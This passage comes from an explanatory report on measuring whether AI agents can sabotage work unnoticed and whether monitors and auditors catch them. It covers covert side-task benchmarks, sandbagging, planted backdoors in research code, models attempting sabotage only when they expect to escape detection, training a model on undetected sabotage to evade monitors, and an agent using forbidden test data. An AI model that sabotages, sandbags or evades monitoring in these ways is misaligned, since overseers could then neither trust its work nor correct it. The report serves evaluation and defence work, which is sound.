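| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are corrected figures from July 2026. METR originally reported a gap of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, almost twice the corrected gap. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 may be smaller because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, while OpenAI had provided GPT-5's in full. Sonnet 4.5 was also easier to catch from its actions alone, which left less room for its reasoning to improve detection. The two rows cover different sets of runs, so comparing them does not show which model is stealthier.

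Showing the reasoning lengthens the record. METR assigned a suspicion score of zero whenever a record was too long for the monitor to process. This affected 23% of runs for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, but less than 4% for every other monitor. Some of the sabotage that these two monitors appeared to miss was therefore in records they could not process. METR plans to split long records into pieces.

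The bigger limitation is that the agents hid the side task poorly. They occasionally disguised it as part of the main task, but much more often they acted very suspiciously or discussed it openly. METR had not trained them for this kind of test or made much effort to improve their performance, and it warns that the monitors' results may not carry over to agents that hide their work consistently. METR had also done little to tune the monitors. The prototype is therefore more useful as a design for comparing agents and monitors than as an estimate of how well today's models would do in either role.

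METR also suspects that some of its side tasks are unfair to the monitor. An agent can solve some of the short puzzles entirely in its private reasoning and then write down only a number or a few words. METR wants future tests to separate the ability to take a harmful action unnoticed from the ability to think through a hidden problem without showing it. A harmful action leaves a changed file or setting that a perfect reviewer could find, while hidden reasoning may leave nothing to find.

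### Planted sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Whether harm leaves evidence also matters for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Ward, van der Weij and colleagues tested both sandbagging and planted sabotage in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* (2025). They started from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of realistic machine-learning tasks, and added tasks that require the agent to sabotage its code, either by implanting a backdoor or by making the model it is building fail on new data. The most advanced agents at the time made meaningful progress on these tasks.

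To test sandbagging, Ward and colleagues kept the benchmark's original tasks and asked agents to perform at a specified level below their real ability, which the agents could do. Language models acting as monitors were good at detecting attempts to sabotage code, but sandbagging appeared harder to detect. Combining the judgements of several monitors worked well, but Ward and colleagues warn that monitoring may not be reliable enough to prevent sabotage where the stakes are high.

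A likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor adds something the task did not require, while a mediocre result could come from honest effort. An evaluator can recognise sandbagging by comparing the result with what the same agent achieves when it tries its best, but a reviewer who sees only one run cannot make that comparison.

Anthropic's 2025 report describes a similar test with a more reassuring result. Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research deliberately badly while a weaker monitor watched. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor would catch it often enough, or produced adequate work. The two studies are compatible, because being able to reach a chosen score doesn't mean a model can make the shortfall look natural. They also used different tasks and monitors, and both predate the current generation of models.

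### From other work to code

None of these designs fully reproduces code review. LinuxArena, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp, is probably the closest to everyday software work. The agent operates a real Linux machine and has a main task in software engineering or system administration and a side task, such as stealing a login credential. Anthropic uses an adapted set of these tasks because it considers them closer than SHADE-Arena to the way its models actually work. The monitor reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning.

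A reviewer of a pull request usually sees only the changed code and a description, without the agent's reasoning or the commands it ran. Stealing a credential is also a separate action that the main task does not require, whereas a disguised flaw is part of the code the agent was supposed to write. A monitor could be excellent at spotting stray actions and still be poor at finding such a flaw, so high detection rates in LinuxArena or METR's prototype do not show that code review would work as well. The backdoor tasks in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* are closer to disguised flaws because the agent sabotages the code it was asked to produce.

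Several of METR's tasks are further removed from code and resemble routine office work, such as finding a fact online or copying a line of text into a file. They can still measure abilities that a saboteur would need in any setting, including keeping the side task out of visible reasoning and avoiding conspicuous actions. Failing such a test is stronger evidence about coding than passing it, because a model that cannot stop mentioning a simple secret task will probably also be caught by a monitor that reads its reasoning when it writes code. A model that passes can be discreet, but it might still be unable to write a harmful defect that works and looks ordinary.

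Some direct evidence suggests that stealth carries over from one kind of test to another. In an experiment Anthropic reported in June 2026, researchers trained Mythos 5 on records of undetected sabotage from Minimal-LinuxBench, the earlier test, which is set in software environments. They then ran it on SHADE-Arena, which they had kept out of the training. With its reasoning visible, Mythos 5 evaded the monitor significantly more often than before. The gain was smaller than that from an optimised prompt, and the training also made the model decline the side task more often. The experiment tested transfer from software environments to SHADE-Arena, so it does not show whether practice at other work would make a model better at hiding flaws in code.

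Mythos 5's successes on SHADE-Arena were concentrated in a few of the 24 tasks, as were those of earlier models. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator included. This makes it a poor basis for predicting how a model would do on a different kind of task, such as writing a disguised flaw.

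## How outcomes become a score

Two models can have the same stealth success rate for different reasons, because the rate depends on both how often a model completes the hidden side task and how often its work goes undetected.

### Completing the task and escaping notice

The stealth success rate is the product of two factors:

stealth success rate = share of attempts completed × share of completed attempts not flagged

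This table uses invented figures to illustrate the split.

| | Attempts completed | Completed attempts not flagged | Stealth success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 18% |
| Model B | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Model A often fails at the side task, but the reviewer misses almost half of the side tasks it completes. If a later version completed every side task but hid them no better, the score would rise to 45%. Its developer therefore needs a better reviewer before deploying a more skilled model. Model B already has the skill, and only the reviewer keeps its score down, so the priority is to make sure that review happens. If the reviewer read only two-thirds of the changes, chosen at random, and the rest were accepted without review, Model A's score would rise from 18% to 25%, and Model B's to 42%.

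Evaluators have to calculate the share of attempts that go unflagged from completed attempts alone. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monitor flagged more runs than the model completed. Failed attempts can look suspicious too, and the model behaved somewhat more suspiciously whenever it had the side-task instruction, even when it didn't attempt the task. For the SHUSHCAST prototype, METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also reports results for completed runs alone, which reduces the effect of refusals.

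The split matters for an argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model scored 18% on SHADE-Arena when the monitor could read its reasoning. From this, Anthropic concluded that it would very probably catch a model of similar ability that had a genuine hidden goal. But some of the other 82% of attempts may have failed without raising an alarm. With the invented figures for Model A, the monitor would catch a completed side task in only 22% of attempts, plus any failed attempts it flagged. Even so, ten independent attempts would expose the model more than 90% of the time. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for persistent sabotage. For a single attempt, it depends on how many completed side tasks the monitor misses, which can't be determined from the score alone.

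Later results suggest that Model A is plausible. On LinuxArena in September 2026, Anthropic measured a stealth success rate of about 22% for Mythos 5.1 without extended thinking. The model completed the side task in about half of its attempts, so the monitor must have missed roughly 40% of the completed side tasks.

These tests normally tell the model to attempt the side task every time, but a saboteur might also act only when it expected to get away with it. Anthropic therefore refined a set of prompts to see how well Mythos Preview could do if it was selective in this way. On SHADE-Arena, the prompts made the model more successful when it attempted the side task. With the most aggressive version, the model attempted only one task, and the monitor consistently missed it. The same prompts failed on Minimal-LinuxBench, where the model picked the wrong tasks and was less stealthy. An overall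 score can hide this selectivity. For example, a model that attempted only one of 24 tasks and always succeeded at it would score 4%.

### Where the reviewer draws the line

Data from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) show how much the choice of threshold matters. Human auditors read records of research projects, some of which an expert had sabotaged, and estimated the probability of sabotage for each project. The table applies three thresholds to the same 55 audits of sabotaged work and 49 audits of honest work.

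| Flag if the estimate is at least | Sabotaged work flagged | Sabotaged work missed | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 18% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 70% | 22% | 78% | 20% |

The work and the auditors' estimates are the same in every row, but the share of sabotage that escapes ranges from 18% to 78% depending on the threshold. At the threshold where 18% escaped, the auditors also flagged nearly three-quarters of the honest work, so the 18% alone could make them seem better at their job than they were.

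Readers need the reviewer's false alarm rate to interpret a stealth score. A low score may mean that the model hides harmful code badly, or that the reviewer flags almost all code, including harmless code.

Reviewers use their scales differently, so knowing the threshold is not enough. Anthropic's 2025 monitor used a threshold of 30 out of 100 to flag a run. For one pair of models, METR needed a threshold of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 to get its intended false alarm rate of 5%. A rating of 20 out of 100, or 0.2, would pass under Anthropic's threshold but be flagged under METR's.

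The false alarm rate also depends on which honest runs the evaluator uses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. In code review, honest changes to password handling would probably cause more false alarms than changes to a help page. An evaluator who measured false alarms only on help pages would set the threshold too low for security work. Thresholds can also perform differently on new data. In the same study, one detector's threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% in the final test.

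### When sabotage is rare

Tests usually contain a lot of sabotage, because evaluators need enough cases to measure detection. Real work presumably contains very little, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 pull request in 1,000 contains sabotage, and that a reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 pull requests, the reviewer would produce these results:

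| Invented example | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sabotaged pull requests | 80 | 20 |
| 99,900 harmless pull requests | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The reviewer raises 5,075 alarms and is right in 80 of them, or 1.6%. In general, if *p* is the share of sabotaged changes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

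Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a reviewer caught all 100 sabotaged changes, just under 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 80% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one alarm for every 1,250 harmless changes.

The invented reviewer is about as good as some real ones. In October 2025, METR tested monitors on MALT, a collection of records of agents' work that includes cheating and deliberate underperformance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the bad runs. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT doesn't meaningfully estimate how often models behave this way, because METR searched for some of those runs and prompted models to produce others.

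A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC does not depend on how common sabotage is. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would give about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were attacks. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

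A detector's alarms can be correct far less often in use than in testing if the failures it looks for are rarer in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs. At least 97% of its alarms were correct on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. With a false alarm rate of 10%, only 6% of its alarms would be correct if 1% of runs failed. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' outputs for hidden intentions, also found that the share of correct alarms fell sharply as such intentions became rarer.

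In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' flags at the 50% threshold would be correct. They present this as an illustration, because people may judge differently when they expect little sabotage.

Alarms that are mostly false can still be useful. When the invented reviewer flags a change, the chance that the change is sabotage rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63, and people could find 80% of the sabotage by investigating the flagged 5% of changes. That works only if they have time to investigate properly and stay alert after dozens of false alarms in a row. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

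### What a small test can rule out

If a model never succeeds in a test, its true stealth success rate may still be well above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model has no successes in 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 14%. With no successes in 300 attempts, it is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit. The limit is one-sided, which is appropriate when the only question is how high the rate could be. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 20 attempts would reach 17%.

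The same caution applies to reviewers that raise no false alarms. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, none of the 49 audits of honest work gave a sabotage probability of 90% or more, but the true false alarm rate at that threshold could still be about 6%, even if all the audits were independent. Only 2 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work reached 90%, too few to show that such high confidence reliably indicates sabotage.

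The most common formula for a margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, so it fails on small tests. It also gives a margin of zero when a model never succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Wilson intervals, which Anthropic used for Minimal-LinuxBench in April 2026, give a sensible upper limit even when there are no successes.

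Splitting the score into its two factors leaves less data for each conclusion. If the invented Model A had made 100 attempts, only the 40 completed ones would count toward its unflagged rate of 45%, and the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 60%. Model B would have 90 completed attempts, and the interval around its 20% rate would run from about 13% to 29%.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

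Running each task many times adds less information than the number of runs suggests, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on only 35. Two sessions of 512 runs produced 103 and 97 successes. This close agreement shows that the result is repeatable on the same tasks, but the agent could do much better or worse on others.

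As an illustration, suppose a test with 300 attempts consists of 15 runs on each of 20 tasks. If the task alone determined the outcome, the test would contain only 20 independent observations. After no successes, the upper limit would be 14% instead of 1%. Most real tests fall somewhere in between, and a standard formula approximates the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information:

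effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always have the same outcome. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts give only as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 8%. An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from other results.

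A better way to calculate uncertainty is to resample whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this for 15 tasks with five runs each, and notes that intervals based on separate attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. Treating related questions as independent also makes intervals too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error, a measure of how far a score may be off by chance.

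More runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. On 99 programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeating runs could narrow the uncertainty interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

Published uncertainty intervals for covert-task tests do not always account for the choice of tasks. For SHADE-Arena, Anthropic weights the 24 tasks equally but calculates its intervals by resampling attempts rather than tasks. METR notes that its intervals do not directly reflect which side tasks it selected. Such intervals describe how precisely the evaluators measured performance on the chosen tasks, and a different set of tasks could change the score by more than the intervals suggest.

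Shenoy and colleagues resampled both research projects and auditors, which is the more demanding approach. Their human auditors had an AUROC of 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. The interval includes 0.5, so the auditors may have done no better than guessing.

### Comparing one score with another

A test can change substantially while keeping its name, as Mythos Preview's scores on SHADE-Arena show. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a stealth success rate of 4 to 5% with the model's reasoning visible. By September, it reported 16 to 17% for the same model. Anthropic had replaced the monitor with a newer model, started using automated search to find better prompts, and started reporting each model's best result. The prompts probably explain most of the increase, since a newer monitor should catch more, but the effects cannot be separated from the two scores alone.

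A report therefore has to describe the test in enough detail for readers to tell whether two scores are comparable:

| What to state | Details that affect the score |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Which model or person judged the work, with what instructions, and what they could see |
| Threshold | The cut-off, the resulting false alarm rate, and the number and type of honest runs used to measure it |
| Tasks | How many there were, what they involved, and whether success required completing the main task |
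| Attempts | The number of runs per task, the treatment of errors and refusals, and how the evaluator calculated uncertainty |
| Elicitation | Which prompts the evaluator tried, how it chose among them, and whether it trained the model for the test |
| Access to reasoning | Whether the reviewer saw the model's reasoning in full, in summary or not at all |

Seemingly minor choices can affect the score. For example, Anthropic excludes attempts that produce errors, while METR's prototype counted records as unsuspicious if they were too long for the monitor.

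Reporting the best of several prompts also tends to inflate a score, because the top result is partly due to luck. If ten prompts each had a true success rate of 10% and were given 100 independent attempts, the best would typically score about 15%. An evaluator can correct for this by running the best prompt again and reporting only the new attempts. Some overestimation may be acceptable in a safety test, but it makes comparisons unfair if one model was tested with many more prompts than another.

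Even a fair comparison does not show how high a model must score to be considered dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 report that SHADE-Arena had no human baseline or other basis for setting a clear threshold of concern.

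## Human and model auditors searching for planted flaws

ASMR-Bench (also called Auditing Sabotage Bench), a 2026 benchmark of sabotaged machine-learning research code, includes the human comparison that SHADE-Arena lacks. Human and model auditors judged the same projects and tried to identify what was wrong with them. Like code reviewers, they saw finished work, whereas the monitors in most covert-task tests read a record of how the agent produced it.

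### Nine projects with an even chance of sabotage

The researchers chose nine existing machine-learning projects, each with a paper and a codebase. For each project they prepared an honest version of the code, which reproduces a key finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which give a qualitatively different result. They did not change the paper's description of the method, but the sabotaged code could depart from it. The harm is therefore a false research conclusion, whereas a disguised flaw in ordinary software might let in an attacker. A company that trusted such a conclusion could abandon a safety technique that works.

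In each audit, the codebase had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and listed five proposed fixes in order of preference. The AUROC is calculated from these probabilities. The top-1 fix rate is the share of sabotaged codebases for which the auditor's first proposed fix is right, and the top-5 fix rate is the share for which any of the five is right.

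Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the model auditors. The researchers tested them with the paper alone, with the code but without being able to run experiments, and with the ability to run experiments. Human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. They could run experiments and take breaks while these finished, and they also received the output of an audit by GPT-5.2.

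The researchers later had models create sabotaged versions too. The table shows the main results for auditors who could run experiments, along with the best scores against the flaws that Opus 4.6 made.

| Auditor | Who made the flaws | AUROC | Right fix first | Right fix in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | A person | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| Humans with a model's audit | A person | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
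| Best model scores | Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance, but it means Gemini would rate the honest codebase as more suspicious than the sabotaged one in nearly a quarter of random pairs. All five of Gemini's proposals were wrong for almost half of the sabotaged codebases. The humans were somewhat worse at separating sabotaged from honest code, but about as good at finding the flaw. Newer models have since replaced all three that the researchers tested, and they may be better at both auditing and sabotage.

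### Detecting sabotage and locating the flaw

An auditor can correctly conclude that a codebase is sabotaged but point to the wrong place. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of models that look for ordinary vulnerabilities, describes a model that correctly called some code vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one. A test that scored only the verdict would have marked this answer correct, but a developer who trusted the explanation would probably have changed the wrong line and left the flaw in place.

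Radiologists make the same distinction. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) separately counted how often readers recognised that a case contained cancer and how often they marked the lesion itself.

The opposite error also occurs. Opus 4.6 usually put the probability of sabotage below 50%, even in audits where it had found the problem and proposed a correct fix. Models that look for vulnerabilities have a similar weakness. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), every model failed to reconcile its reasoning with its final verdict in 50 to 69% of cases.

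Which score matters more depends on what the team does after the audit. A team can reject a suspicious pull request without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Throwing away a research project wastes much more work, so the team would rather find the flaw and repair it. It can test a proposed fix by rerunning the experiment with the fix applied. If the main finding changes, the fix matters, whether the flaw was sabotage or a mistake. An auditor like Opus 4.6 could therefore be useful to a team that tested its proposed fixes and ignored its verdicts.

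Fix rates count only sabotaged codebases, so an auditor is not penalised for proposing five pointless changes to every honest project. The limit of five at least prevents auditors from improving their score by listing every line they dislike. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a particular bug, but also more likely to include invented problems and trivial complaints.

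### Honest oddities and auditors' confidence

Real research code contains bugs, odd patterns and questionable choices unrelated to sabotage. In ASMR-Bench, these made auditors more suspicious of honest codebases and took up places on their lists of fixes. The auditors often found something suspicious easily but struggled to decide whether it was deliberate.

Discrepancies that nobody planted are common in research code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected cases in which published code did not do what the paper said. The causes they list are mostly mundane, such as different people writing the code and the paper, someone simplifying the description for readers, or the code changing after the text is finished. For 20 papers, they combined the mismatches they already knew about with others that models had flagged and a person had confirmed. After excluding minor ones, they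 had 129 mismatches, more than six per paper. An auditor could therefore fill a list of five with real discrepancies and still miss the one a saboteur had planted.

Auditors also notice only some of the oddities. In the same study, the best of 22 models found 46.7% of the 92 documented mismatches in real projects. Two auditors of the same honest code may therefore notice different problems and differ in how suspicious they become.

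Code that an evaluator has labelled correct can still contain real problems. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), researchers read 20 of the objections a model raised to scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions. Others arose because the benchmark's instructions contradicted themselves or its tests were too weak. The researchers did not establish which objections identified defects, so an apparent false alarm in such a test may be partly due to an incorrect label.

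This difficulty is less visible in clean test cases. *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes an automated checker for mistakes in scientific code, reports 97.7% accuracy on curated test files and 62% on code from published papers. ASMR-Bench is more realistic because it is built from real projects. The honest and sabotaged versions of each project share much of their code, so an auditor who reacts only to oddities in the original code would suspect both versions, which would not improve the auditor's AUROC.

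Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the humans were too suspicious of these oddities and gave most codebases a probability of sabotage above 50%. Opus 4.6 tended to regard the same oddities as reasonable decisions. Both tendencies make an auditor poorly calibrated. If an auditor is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the codebases it gives a 70% probability are sabotaged. When half of the codebases are sabotaged, its probabilities should average about 50%.

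AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Gemini had the best AUROC even though it flagged almost everything it noticed. It also often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to stay closer to 50%. A team could partly correct a consistent bias by choosing a different threshold for each model. Choosing those thresholds requires measuring false alarms on many honest projects, because with nine, one false alarm changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

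Human auditors' bias is harder to correct across a group because it differs from person to person. Suppose one auditor gives an honest codebase 60% and a sabotaged one 80%, while a more trusting auditor gives another honest codebase 20% and another sabotaged one 40%. Each ranks their own pair correctly. When their ratings are pooled, however, the trusting auditor's sabotaged codebase ranks below the suspicious auditor's honest one. Only three of the four possible pairs are then in the right order, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. Such differences lowered the humans' score in ASMR-Bench, whereas each model's ratings were fairly consistent. Some of the gap between 0.77 and 0.68 may reflect how differently people use the scale, and comparing ratings only within each auditor would show how much.

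When research is honest, an auditor can often settle a doubt by asking the author. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that authors at the MLSys 2026 conference repaired or clarified the problems an auditing agent had raised. It also warns that audit mistakes can lead people to reject correct results. Asking is less useful if the author is a model suspected of sabotage, since its explanation may be part of the deception.

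### What people add to a model's audit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to describe the people in a human baseline, the testing conditions and any differences from the model's test. Two testing conditions limit what the human results in ASMR-Bench can show. The auditors had two hours, which they said was not a lot of time, and they relied heavily on language models to understand the code and find the sabotage. Their AUROC of 0.68 therefore measures how well people audit in limited time with help from models. Experts who knew the project and had a week might do much better.

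All the human auditors received GPT-5.2's audit, so the experiment cannot show whether the audit helped them. Three other studies included people who worked without a model's help, but none of those studies used sabotaged research code.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the least encouraging result for assisted review. The researchers planted 48 quality problems in small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some reviewers started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, so the developers who received those reviews added little.

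Reviewers who had an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without one. They kept 89% of its points on average, but saved no time and were no more confident. The researchers gave a third group a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as a model's work. These reviewers usually reported all the problems but took about as long as the others. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have written their own.

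McAleese and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written, then compared reviews by models, by other contractors working alone, and by contractors who started from a model's critique. The models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the unaided contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from a critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone but made fewer false claims. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

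The largest effect was in the most recent comparison, *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated a paper from an AI agent's research and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or records. Eight people had an hour to review it. Four had only the paper and the code, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the research records and an auditing agent that could search them, and they found an average of 3.50 each. Of the 21 problems the first group reported, 1 matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the second group.

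Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and the second group had better records as well as an agent. But the difference from the ChatGPT experiment makes sense. Tufano and colleagues used programs of 75 to 528 lines, which a developer can read in full, while nobody could read the whole codebase of a long research project in an hour. The auditing agent also answered questions, so people could challenge it. In one session, a participant used a figure to dispute an alleged statistical error, and the agent withdrew the claim.

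Like the people in this last study, auditors in ASMR-Bench depended on models to understand a large codebase, so they would plausibly have done worse without help. GPT-5.2's audit may also have drawn their attention away from flaws it had missed. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some auditors no help, some the audit at the start, and some the audit only after they had recorded their own judgement.

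The order of review would matter most if people and models tend to miss different things. Lewis and colleagues saw this pattern when 35 readers and an AI model judged the same 30 mammograms. Six cases were misjudged by most readers and seven by the model, but only one case was in both groups. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that two independent readings might catch more than either alone, and a person who sees the model's answer first is no longer reading independently.

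### From nine codebases to real research

ASMR-Bench has too few projects for small differences in scores to mean much. In the worst case, nine projects provide only nine independent observations. Four successes out of nine would be 44%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 73%. The gap between Gemini's top-1 fix rate of 42% and the humans' 38% is much smaller than that interval. The developers describe the benchmark as exploratory and easy to overfit, meaning that someone could tune an auditor to these nine projects without making it better at others.

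Using published papers may also make the auditors look better than they would on new research by an AI system. If a paper's real result was in a model's training data, the model may flag the code because it produces a different result. New research has no published result to compare against. In *SciCoQA*, most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which were largely absent from their training data.

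The task is also harder for auditors than it might be in practice. The person who made the sabotaged versions could rerun experiments and discard alterations that didn't change the finding, so auditors saw only the ones that worked. A model inside a company might have to run its experiments while a monitor watches, and the monitor could notice if the model left results out of its report.

People may be less alert when sabotage is rarer than in ASMR-Bench, where a project has an even chance of being sabotaged. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants looked for a target among other objects. They found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did, and their false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners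 also tend to miss rare targets, and that the effect is hard to reduce. Reading code is a different task, but an auditor who has seen a hundred projects without sabotage in a row could easily start to explain away a detail that reveals it.

### Flaws made by models

The researchers also asked Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to sabotage the honest codebases, and Opus 4.6 did better. Auditors found its versions about as hard to tell from honest code as the human-made ones, with a best AUROC of 0.80, but they located its flaws much more often. The best top-1 fix rate was 68% for Opus 4.6's sabotage, compared with 42% for the human-made sabotage.

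The best auditor made five proposals per case and still missed the flaw in 27% of the cases where a model had planted it. The auditors and the saboteur were models of similar ability, and in most earlier tests a monitor about as capable as the agent could catch it. The developers attribute the difference to the saboteur being free to try several ideas before committing to one, whereas most covert-task tests monitor every action.

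This suggests giving auditors the history of a project as well as the finished code, but the benefit depends on what the history contains. Queen and colleagues had models check 50 claims from a research report, half of which the researchers had corrupted. The best model had an F1 score of 0.965 with the full research records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of false claims an auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The same kind of audit also found that an agent had downloaded test data it had been told not to use, a violation nobody had planted.

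In that experiment, an auditor could find the errors in the false report by comparing it with the accurate records. Sabotaged research may contain no contradiction between the two, because the records can accurately describe an experiment that was flawed from the start.

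## How well automated reviewers catch real vulnerabilities

A stealth score depends partly on how strong the reviewer is, so evaluators need to measure that too. They can do so by giving the reviewer code changes with known vulnerabilities and counting how many it finds. Three studies from the second half of 2026 use this method with vulnerabilities from real software, nearly all of them introduced by accident.

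### Changes that introduced a vulnerability

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 265 past changes to nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all introduced a vulnerability that was later reported and fixed. Seven were attempted repairs that left a vulnerability in place.

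The SecPRBench benchmark gives a reviewing agent the changed lines, the author's message and the rest of the code, but not the project's history or any hint about the flaw. The agent returns a list of findings and gets credit only if one of them correctly explains the cause of the known vulnerability, so a vague warning about the right line doesn't count. For each case, the researchers also made a repaired version by adding the later fix to the original change.

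| Reviewing model | Vulnerabilities found | Repaired changes with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 75.8% |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant.

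The last column is not a false alarm rate, because nobody checked whether the findings on repaired changes described real problems. Yang and colleagues say their results give no such rate. They report that no agent was credited with finding the original flaw in a repaired version, but the scoring almost guaranteed this. An agent gets credit only if the flaw is present in the code, so one that wrongly reported a repaired flaw would also have received none.

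The column shows that a finding alone is weak evidence that a change is vulnerable. Blocking every change on which Opus 5.5 reported something would have stopped 98% of the vulnerable changes and 85% of the repaired ones, so the findings are useful only to someone who reads and checks them.

In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the cause of the vulnerability but described a different problem. In another 22%, it opened such a file but reported nothing.

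The agents also tended to miss the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 of the 265, and adding the other five models brought the total to only 242. If the models' misses had been independent, you would expect fewer than one vulnerability to escape all eight, but 23 did. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether these cases were especially difficult, the grading was too strict, or the models shared gaps in their training. Whatever the cause, having several different models review each change, as Monperrus proposes, would give less protection than if their misses were independent, even against vulnerabilities introduced by accident.

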